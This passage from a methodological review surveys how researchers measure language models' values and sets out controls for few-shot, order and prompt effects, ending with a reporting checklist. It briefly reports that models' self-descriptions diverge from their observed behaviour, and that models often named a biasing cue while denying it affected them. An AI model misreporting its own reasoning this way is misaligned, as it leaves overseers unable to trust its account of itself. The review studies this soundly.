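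The error could also make the formats seem to agree when they don't. The same program labelled the prepared responses and the free answers, so if it rarely labelled text as expressing power, power would place low in every ranking. No configuration had enough scored text in all four collections to show that its free answers expressed the same values as its ratings or choices.

### Models that prefer their own answers

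The largest effect in the study came from a fourth test. Chetvergov and colleagues asked each model to choose between its own free answer and each prepared response, showing each pair in both orders. The model scored +1 if it chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the prepared response both times, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The average includes these zeros because a change of choice is an observed result, unlike a missing reply.

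All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answers, with a median effect of 0.790. A model would show an effect of that size if, for example, it chose its own answer in both orders 85 percent of the time, chose the prepared response in both orders 6 percent of the time, and changed its choice with the order in the remaining 9 percent.

This looks like strong evidence of a stable preference, but it isn't clear what the preference is for. The prompt for the free answer asked what should be done and why, so the model's own answer included reasons, and it could also combine the best parts of both prepared responses. A model might choose such an answer no matter who wrote it. The experiment didn't offer models each other's free answers, which would have helped to show whether they preferred their own words or fuller answers. Models also often preferred their own answers when the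 values scored in those answers differed from the values in their ratings and choices.

### Short answers and long ones

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether a one-line choice and a long argument reveal the same values. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For short answers, a model picked one of two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action came with a list of values, such as honesty and courage for disclosing an illness, or privacy for keeping quiet about it. Nair and Wang estimated the strength of each value with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team games that shares the credit for a win among everyone on the team.

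For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those that reflected its own preferences first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value that usually appeared early counted as strongly preferred. The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Instruction-tuned models were somewhat more consistent than base models, though not in every comparison. Length mattered even among the long answers, since the rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other more than either agreed with the rankings from 5.

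The weak correlation shows that a researcher can't substitute one measurement for the other. It is less convincing as evidence that the models' values changed with length, because much else differed between the formats. In the short format, "Action 1" always meant doing something and "Action 2" always meant not doing it, so a habit of answering "Action 1" would have raised every value associated with acting. The long format relied on GPT-4o's labels, which could have counted values that an argument mentioned only to reject. The base models also received three few-shot examples before the short questions. The paper doesn't mention any for the long ones, so the examples may have caused part of the gap between formats in those models.

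Noise also limits how well two measurements can agree. A measurement's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself, and the highest correlation to expect between two measurements is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, two measurements of identical underlying values would have a correlation of only about 0.55. The OLMo model's rankings were inconsistent even between repeated long answers to the same prompts, so the poor match between its long-answer and short-answer rankings is weak evidence that length affects them.

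### What models say about themselves

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) took this limit into account when comparing models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. The models rated each of 300 statements about chatbot behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, 30 times in fresh conversations. The ratings formed five highly reliable traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

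When Contreras compared the 25 models, human ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with ratings by language-model judges, but at only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. Noise in the human ratings capped the possible correlations at 0.55 to 0.78. For guardedness, the trait on which people and judges agreed most, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a self-description correlation of 0.40.

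One result suggests caution about automated scoring. On responsiveness, a broad trait of being a helpful assistant, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the automated judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. This difference was only just significant, even without correcting for testing five traits. The models and the judges may have learned the same idea of a good assistant, which the people reading the replies didn't fully share. The judges' prompts also contained four worked examples, which could have influenced their scores.

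### Preferences with nothing at stake

Models also show regular preferences when no obvious value is involved. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities. They asked which option the model preferred, using 50 paraphrases of the question and 200 pairs of each kind, shown in both orders.

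Several preferences remained when the researchers averaged over all the wordings. The five models they compared on numbers and names chose the larger number in 70 to 79 percent of pairs. Names more common among babies born in 2020 were chosen 65 to 75 percent of the time, and names more common in 1960 only 34 to 42 percent. The models also favoured names with soft sounds, like the made-up word "bouba", but less strongly. Among the fictional cities, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured names from mythology and the ancient world under almost every wording, and disfavoured names based on chess or medieval trades.

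The effect of position was much less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed name 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 57 percent for the other four models. GPT-5 Mini chose the first-listed city only 39 percent of the time. Models also seemed to choose the first option more often after commands such as "Please indicate" than after questions. Asking "which one would you put first?" led Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the name that came first in the alphabet. Other wordings had effects that the researchers couldn't explain. Wording accounted for roughly 1 to 20 percent of the variation in results, and its effect on Gemini 3 Flash's choices of numbers and names was indistinguishable from noise.

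In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues found the order of items that best fitted the answers under each wording, then counted the answers that contradicted it. When the items were numbers, only 0.2 percent of answers contradicted the order if the question was which to "put first", compared with a third if it was which the model would "personally fancy". The most coherent answers came from the question that the model had apparently treated as an instruction to sort. A ranking of values can likewise be coherent without showing what the model cares about.

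### Claude in ordinary conversations

Experimental questions differ from the ones people bring to a chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which a user gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models and 20 languages.

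An earlier Anthropic study catalogued 3,307 values in Claude's replies. It defined a value as a consideration that appears to influence a reply, which describes the text rather than anything inside the model. For the new study, the researchers grouped these into 339 values, had Claude mark each one as present or absent in every conversation, and looked for values that tended to occur together. They found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

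The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Without this step, Claude could look warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often. The four axes capture only about 15 percent of the variation that remains after the adjustment, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 percent of the time, so the difference is real but small. Across languages, Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi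 and one in Russian, could get different impressions of its quality.

These conversations avoid several problems with laboratory tests. They don't force a choice between two letters, and most contain no questionnaire for the model to recognise. They also include the writing tasks that can reorder a model's preferences. But nobody assigned users to models at random. Someone who wants blunt criticism may choose Opus 4.7 and then phrase requests in ways that invite it. Broad labels for task and topic would miss much of this. Adjusting for users' values could also remove a real difference between models, if Claude's caution led users to talk about safety themselves.

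The study didn't vary the system prompt either, and Anthropic mentions this as a possible future experiment. If the models had different system prompts, some of the differences between them could come from the prompts. Longer conversations also contain Claude's own earlier replies, which can act as examples for the later ones.

Anthropic was studying its own models, and one of the three, Sonnet 4.6, also assigned the labels. The company reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but it doesn't rule out remaining language bias. It also says the profiles match how users and staff describe the models. The Decoder objects that this isn't an independent check, since Anthropic had already described the models in similar terms. The objection is weaker for the differences between languages, because Anthropic says it didn't deliberately choose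 them and can't yet explain them.

### Agreement that points to a disposition

The match between ratings and choices supports a stable leaning better than the other agreements described here. It held in all four collections, and neither measure needed a scorer to interpret the model's answers. But both measure reactions to the same prepared text, and a disposition should also predict what a model does in a new setting.

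The evidence on whether these methods agree is mixed. Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, ranked values from models' single replies to about 44,000 questions. The rankings predicted held-out comparisons with 62 percent accuracy for o4-mini and 88 percent for Grok-4. For four of the more predictable models, they also predicted better than chance which value would prevail in long conversations with an automated auditor. However, the conversation test covered only 20 pairs of values, selected because the rankings predicted clear differences, and language models scored both the single replies and the conversations.

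*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utility scales predicted 94 percent of held-out choices across seven models, yet its title refers to a "utility-behavior gap". In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers estimated models' preferences from their answers and used them to predict how the models would play the last round of economic games, where a failure to plan ahead can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would earn for themselves.

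A leaning that comes from shared training is still real. If a developer trained a model to be honest and it favours honesty in every format, it has a disposition towards honesty. Shared training is a problem when researchers treat several models as independent evidence. Models from four developers all preferred recent baby names, probably because they learned from similar text, so their agreement adds little to what one of them would show. Shared training is also a problem when one model scores another, as Contreras's result for responsiveness suggests, and the concern is greater when both come from the same developer.

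None of these studies tested the same pair of values, such as truth and loyalty, across ratings, choices, free text and real conversations. The strong leaning towards truth that Yuan and colleagues found comes from choices between two actions.

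## Controls needed before a value is attributed to a model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model favours loyalty or truth when people ask it for advice about their families. The researcher can add conditions to the study one at a time, each ruling out an explanation that the earlier ones left open.

Researchers should first state the claim they want to make. One prompt is enough for a claim about that prompt, but a claim about family advice in general needs a list of the system prompts, tasks and answer formats that users will bring. Researchers should also write down in advance which changes ought to alter the answer. For example, if the model is asked whether to urge a brother to confess, evidence that he has put his wife in danger is a reason to say yes, but swapping the answer labels A and B should not change its advice.

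The first run is zero-shot, in fresh conversations and with the actions presented in both orders. This rules out examples as an explanation for the answers, but not the wording, system prompt or answer format. Repeating the run shows how much the answers vary by chance. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, where five model families had to choose which of two groups to save from death. Rerunning the same prompts changed the choice rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. Adding a short cue that favoured one group, such as a survey result or three examples, changed it by 15.0 points.

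### Placebo, balanced and reversed examples

Placebo examples have the same layout, length and answer letters as the real examples but no value content. A placebo could be a question about whether to pack the books or the plates first. If placebos alone change the model's answer to the test question, the extra text or the format is enough to change it, and only the further difference made by the real examples can come from their value content. Placebos can't show what the model learns from that content, which could be a priority, a kind of person or a style.

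A placebo may also have its own effects. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* found that unrelated stories shifted moral judgements, and Blandfort and colleagues found similar effects with single sentences. For Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, a remark that one group listens to more jazz had a larger effect than a survey result on which group people preferred to save. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.2's preference for saving poor people over rich ones fell by about 11 points when the prompt included an incorrect sum. Using several placebos and reporting the spread of results is therefore safer than relying on one.

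In a balanced set of examples, the values conflict, and each wins equally often overall and under each answer letter. In a set of eight examples that set loyalty against truth, each value wins twice as A and twice as B. The order of the examples also has to vary between prompts, because Zhao and colleagues found recency bias in GPT-3 even when the labels were balanced. With these precautions, copying the most common or most recent value or letter can't explain the average result.

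Balanced examples still teach a format in which every reply takes a side. They may also suggest an answerer with no firm priority. On the Bayesian account, the model uses the examples to infer what kind of answerer wrote them. Someone who picks each value half the time produces a given pair of one loyalty and one truth answer with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for someone who favours one value 80 percent of the time. Four such pairs raise the odds of the first answerer over the second by a factor of (0.25/0.16)⁴, or about six. Balanced examples could therefore pull a model towards an even split that it doesn't show zero-shot.

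The researcher reverses the examples by keeping the dilemmas and changing only the answers, so that every answer favors loyalty in one set and truth in the other. The stories and format are the same in both sets, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between the results. The comparison can still miss effects that both sets share.

Blandfort and colleagues found that, without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose to save rich people over poor people 15 percent of the time. The rate rose to 48 percent after three examples favouring the rich, and also rose, to 40 percent, after three favouring the poor. A researcher who ran only the two example sets would find the model nearly indifferent to wealth and miss its strong zero-shot preference for saving the poor.

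The reason may be that every example in both sets chose the smaller group, which could have taught the model to decide by group size. The test questions paired each group with each size equally often, so a model that chose only by size would save the rich half the time. This is an inference, but the incorrect sum had a similar effect. It raised the share of choices for the larger group from about 80 to 93 percent and weakened the preference for the poor.

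Reversal seems especially important for models that reason before answering. Turning reasoning on more than tripled the average effect of examples in the rescue task and on BBQ, the social-bias benchmark. In their written reasoning, models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. Researchers cannot replace reversal by asking the model whether a cue affected it. In 78 percent of a sample of cases where a cue had pushed choices the wrong way, models identified the cue and denied that it had any effect.

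### Crossing the examples with everything else

The researcher then tests each set of examples with every combination of option order, system prompt and answer format. Using both option orders cancels a constant position effect, but a very strong effect can still make the model look neutral between the options. The study therefore also has to report position lock, which is how often the model picks the same position in both orders.

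Varying the system prompt tests whether a model's leaning is specific to one role, but only for the roles tested. A blank system prompt is also a test condition. Huang gave most models no system prompt, while Blandfort and colleagues usually told theirs "You are a helpful assistant." Both choices are reasonable, but neither result necessarily applies to a product whose system prompt tells the model to act as a family counsellor.

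Varying the answer format shows whether a result depends on answer letters or on the words "yes" and "no". Huang removed both by asking models to state a decision in their own words and having two other models classify it. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies, and they agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored. The prompt still offered only two courses of action, so this check doesn't show what a model would advise if it could suggest a third.

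Repeated draws reduce the error due to chance. With 40 draws and a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. More draws from the same prompt would reduce it further, but they would not remove any bias the prompt introduces.

The study should report refusals and unreadable answers for every combination of conditions. In tests by Blandfort and colleagues, Qwen3-235B with reasoning on gave invalid answers in 14.6 percent of trials when the examples favoured the poor and 61.3 percent when they favoured the rich. When so many more answers are missing from one condition than the other, comparing the valid ones directly could be misleading.

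### Four cells of a crossed design

An invented case shows what crossing achieves. A model leans towards loyalty by 0.4 in log-odds. The position effect is 0.6 and the example effect is 1.0. Position is +1 when loyalty is in the slot the model favours and −1 otherwise, and examples are +1 when they favour loyalty and −1 when they favour truth:

log-odds of loyalty = 0.4 + 0.6 × position + 1.0 × examples

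| Position | Examples | Log-odds | Chance of loyalty | Chance with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.0 | 88% | 92% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.8 | 69% | 57% |
| +1 | −1 | 0.0 | 50% | 38% |
| −1 | −1 | −1.2 | 23% | 33% |

A study that ran only the first cell would report that the model chooses loyalty 88 percent of the time. Averaging the log-odds of all four cells gives 0.4, or 60 percent, because the effects cancel: each is positive in two cells and negative in the other two. Averaging the percentages instead gives 58 percent, which is close here, but the difference can be larger when some cells are near 0 or 100 percent.

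The researcher still has to compare the 60 percent with the zero-shot result. Every cell contains examples, so the average includes any effect examples have regardless of which value they favour. Suppose the zero-shot log-odds, averaged over both orders, are −0.4, a probability of 40 percent. Having examples of either kind then adds 0.8 to the log-odds for loyalty, which the researcher can't detect from the four cells alone. If the zero-shot figure is also 60 percent, the shared features of the examples had no net effect.

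The last column adds an interaction of 0.5 × position × examples. The examples now shift the log-odds by 1.5 when loyalty is in the favoured slot and by only 0.5 when it isn't. The average is still 0.4, so reporting it alone would hide this change. Reporting all four cells shows that the effect of the examples depends on position.

### Calibrating against an empty question

Some researchers correct each prompt instead of averaging over several. In contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues use a model's answer probabilities for a content-free question, such as the "N/A" review, to adjust those for the real one:

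q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p is the list of probabilities for the real question and p_cf is the list for the content-free one. W divides each answer's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax function rescales the results to add up to one without changing their order, and the answer with the largest result is the corrected answer. With two answers, this gives the same choice as subtracting the content-free log-odds from the real question's log-odds. In the film-review prompt that gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent chance of being Positive, a review with a 60 percent chance of being Positive would be relabeled Negative, because 0.40/0.382 is larger than 0.60/0.618.

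Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and requires almost no extra computation. It assumes that the bias is the same for every question and that an unbiased model would give each answer equal probability when the question has no content. It also needs access to the answer probabilities. An assistant asked to choose between two empty actions might reasonably decline, which would leave little data for calibration.

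For value questions, calibration removes only part of the effect of examples, because it corrects for copied letters better than for a learned priority. In the first cell of the invented case, the total was 2.0. If the examples had only pushed the model towards a letter, that push would also appear with the empty question, and subtracting 0.6 for position and 1.0 for the examples would recover the leaning of 0.4. If the model had instead learned to prefer loyal actions, the empty question would contain no loyal action to prefer, so calibration would subtract only the 0.6 and leave 1.4, or 80 percent.

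### Estimating how much each condition matters

Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of a measurement. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models that grade short texts. For one model answering dilemmas under n_q prompts, with n_r draws from each, Kishore's coefficient simplifies to

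G = σ²_d / (σ²_d + σ²_dq/n_q + σ²_e/(n_q n_r))

where σ²_d is the variation between dilemmas, σ²_dq measures how far different prompts change the ranking of the dilemmas, and σ²_e is the variation between repeated draws. A value near 1 means that another set of prompts would rank the dilemmas in much the same way.

Kishore's data are simulated, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real models. Repeated runs with one prompt and one model agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.93. Treating the choice of prompt and model as further sources of error lowered the reliability of a single run to 0.74. Running the same prompt and model five times raised it only to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models gave 0.88. Using real data, Huang reports coefficients of 0.79 to 0.97 for graded ratings of moral dilemmas, which suggests that the ordering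 of those dilemmas stays fairly stable when the rating format changes.

The method assumes that effects add up, scores lie on an evenly spaced scale, and the prompts are interchangeable samples from a defined set. Paraphrases can meet the last condition, but opposite sets of examples don't, because the researcher chose them to push answers in known directions. They need separate coefficients, as in the four-cell case. Estimates from a few prompts are also very uncertain. With four wordings, Kishore estimated the variance due to wording at 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

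A high coefficient doesn't make a measurement valid. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into the simulated graders, and none of the checks on reliability or agreement with people detected it. The bias even counted as part of the signal. A preference for caution or inaction could likewise be measured very reliably and mistaken for loyalty.

Multi-prompt evaluation is simpler. The researcher asks the same questions in V different wordings and averages the V results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the uncertainty of such an average. For one model at one temperature, it reduces to roughly

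variance of the average = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_draw/(NVR)

with N dilemmas and R draws for each combination. Only the last two terms shrink with both more dilemmas and more prompts. If a wording shifts every answer, extra dilemmas don't reduce that error at all.

In an invented example, the variance is 1.0 across dilemmas, 0.09 across prompts, 0.2 for the interaction between the two, and 2.0 across draws. Asking 1,000 dilemmas once each in a single wording gives a standard error of 0.31 in log-odds. Asking 100 dilemmas in ten wordings takes the same number of calls and lowers the standard error to 0.15. A researcher who ignored the prompt terms would calculate the first standard error as about 0.05, and could be very confident in a result that another wording would overturn. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, standard errors calculated in the usual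 way were 53 to 70 percent too small.

All wordings of a prompt must have the same meaning, and the number a study needs depends on the task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) averaged its results over five versions of each prompt, each revised by a different language model. It reports that self-ratings of values were moderately sensitive to the wording, while decisions in concrete scenarios were highly stable. Even a very stable average provides little evidence about the effect of examples, because paraphrasing doesn't test other features of the prompt.

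### Telling models apart

Claims that one model is more loyal than another need a further separation. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as emotional arousal, concreteness and morality. The prompts were zero-shot, and each model rated each word five times per scale. They split each rating into parts:

rating = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

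The average rating is μ. The term τ_i is the part of word i's rating that all models share, and β_j is model j's general tendency to rate high or low. The term ι_ij is model j's individuality, meaning how it differs on word i in particular, and ε is noise between repetitions. A model that rates every word one point higher than the others do has a large β_j but no individuality.

Differences between models on particular words accounted for an average of 16.9 percent of the variation, ranging from 4.8 percent for a word's pleasantness to 34.0 percent for its association with gender. In data simulated without such differences, the share stayed below 0.033 percent. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations. These results are good evidence that models differ in more than response style.

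This result can hold alongside the finding of Meyer and colleagues that response bias explains most of the variation between models on personality scales. A personality score averages over many items, so deviations on particular items largely cancel, while a constant tendency to rate high or low does not. The two studies also report shares of different totals.

Kriegmair and Wulff used one zero-shot prompt per scale, so some of the individuality they measured in models could depend on the prompt's wording. They leave open whether the differences between models would persist in richer contexts or predict behaviour. A value study could check for prompt effects by giving every model the same dilemmas under several sets of examples and estimating a separate term for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt. If that term is as large as the individuality estimate ι, a model's supposed individuality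 changes with the prompt.

### A crossed design in practice

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, show how a full swap works when instructions disagree. In one of their experiments, the written documentation for a piece of software describes one behaviour and the tests require another. The model writes the program, and the researchers run it to see which it followed. Each conflict appears in four versions:

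| Trial | Shown first | Shown second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation for behaviour 1 | Tests for behaviour 2 |
| 2 | Tests for behaviour 1 | Documentation for behaviour 2 |
| 3 | Documentation for behaviour 2 | Tests for behaviour 1 |
| 4 | Tests for behaviour 2 | Documentation for behaviour 1 |

Documentation comes first twice and describes each behaviour twice. Neither a preference for whatever comes last nor a preference for behaviour 1 can therefore look like a preference for tests. The preference for a source t is its average rate of selection over the set U of four arrangements:

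P(t) = average over u in U of P(model selects t | u)

Over 67 conflicts, the share of programs that followed the tests ranged from 16.5 percent for Gemma-3-4B to 97.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

The main experiment used the same four arrangements for 550 mathematical conflicts, with pairs of descriptions in different forms. In five of six comparisons, models chose the second description only 51 to 55 percent of the time. In the sixth, between a formula and a sentence built around a formula, they chose it 68 percent of the time. As with moral dilemmas, order mattered most when the alternatives were close. Depending on the model, the answer matched neither description in 0.7 to 5.1 percent of trials. When models were allowed to answer "uncertain", DeepSeek-V4 did so about 6 percent of the time and GPT-5-nano about 17 percent.

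A third experiment, on medical rules, shows why controlling for order and content may not be enough. The researchers paired genuine dosing and age limits with altered ones, making the genuine limit the stricter one in about half the pairs. Models picked the genuine limit only 51 to 57 percent of the time overall, but all nine preferred the stricter limit, some strongly. If the genuine limit had always been the stricter one, this preference would have looked like medical knowledge.

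A value study can use the same design, with truth and loyalty as the two sources and speaking up and keeping quiet as the two behaviours. The researcher would pair the brother's secret with a dilemma where loyalty means speaking up, such as lying to the police for a friend, and show both in both orders. A general preference for inaction would then cancel out. The match will be less exact than in software, because the two stories differ in more than which value requires speaking up.

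### Objections to controlling everything

Testing every combination of conditions quickly requires a large number of replies. Five example conditions (none, placebo, balanced and the two reversed sets), two orders, three system prompts and three formats make 90 combinations. With 100 dilemmas and 20 draws per dilemma, that is 180,000 replies per model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, estimates that crossing all its dimensions would take millions of evaluations per model. The study instead reversed the order of the agree–disagree labels and the answer keys attached to them.

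Partial designs can still be very useful. In a test of safety ratings, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judging models would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. A full crossing with five prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design, for only about 5 percent more improvement. Messing recommends a small pilot to find which conditions matter. Repeated draws are often the best thing to cut. Huang notes that each comparison in one very large experiment still rests on at most 18 dilemmas. All the experiments by Blandfort and colleagues cost around $3,000, so money is not always a serious obstacle.

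Leaving out cells requires an assumption about interactions. In the four-cell case, running only the first and last cells gives log-odds of 2.0 and −1.2, which also average 0.4. The interaction of 0.5 raises them to 2.5 and −0.7, which average 0.9, so the study would report 71 percent instead of 60. The pilot should therefore cross the conditions most likely to interact, which for few-shot prompts are probably examples and option order.

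Another fair objection is that nobody uses an average prompt, and none of the four cells has a 60 percent chance of loyalty. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that situational prompts shift a model's values systematically rather than just adding noise. If so, an average over prompts partly reflects which prompts the researcher chose. For a single product, the best test uses that product's own prompt. For a range of uses, the average should weight each prompt by how common it is. Suppose 90 percent of users give no examples and get loyal advice 40 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent give loyalty examples and get it 80 percent of the time. Users as a whole then get loyal advice 44 percent of the time. Averaging percentages is appropriate here because the goal is to measure how much loyal advice people receive.

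Controls may average away context that ought to matter. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), models decided how much to tip in a restaurant. Telling them that they were in Japan lowered the tips only slightly, although tipping there is considered rude. Yet in multiple-choice tasks from the same study, reordering the options substantially changed the choices of all six models. Averaging over both countries and option orders would treat the country as noise, even though it should affect the answer. Researchers should average over option order but report results for each country separately.

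The effect of few-shot examples is a confound only when the claim is about what the model favours without guidance, not when a user supplies past decisions for it to follow. Blandfort and colleagues add that equal resistance to pressure in both directions isn't always desirable, since a model that resists pressure to discriminate but gives in to pressure against its own bias may be better than one that responds equally to both.

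### A reporting checklist

The prompt, range and disposition claims need increasingly demanding controls. Two other claims are common enough to need their own rows.

| Claim | Minimum controls | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered this way under this prompt | Repeated draws | Full prompt, including the system prompt and any examples; model version and settings; refusals and unreadable answers |
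| The answers in the examples changed the model's choice | Repeated zero-shot run, placebo examples and reversed examples, all in both option orders | Every cell in log-odds, with missing answers for each |
| The model tends to favour this value across a range of uses | Zero-shot prompts and any kinds of examples that users supply, crossed with both orders and a sample of system prompts, tasks and formats from that range | Average, spread, reversals of direction and position lock |
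| One model favours the value more than another | The same dilemmas and crossed conditions for both models | General response bias, separately from differences on particular dilemmas |
| The model has a disposition towards the value | The controls for a range of uses, plus predictions made in advance for new settings and other instruments | How often the predictions held, including failures |
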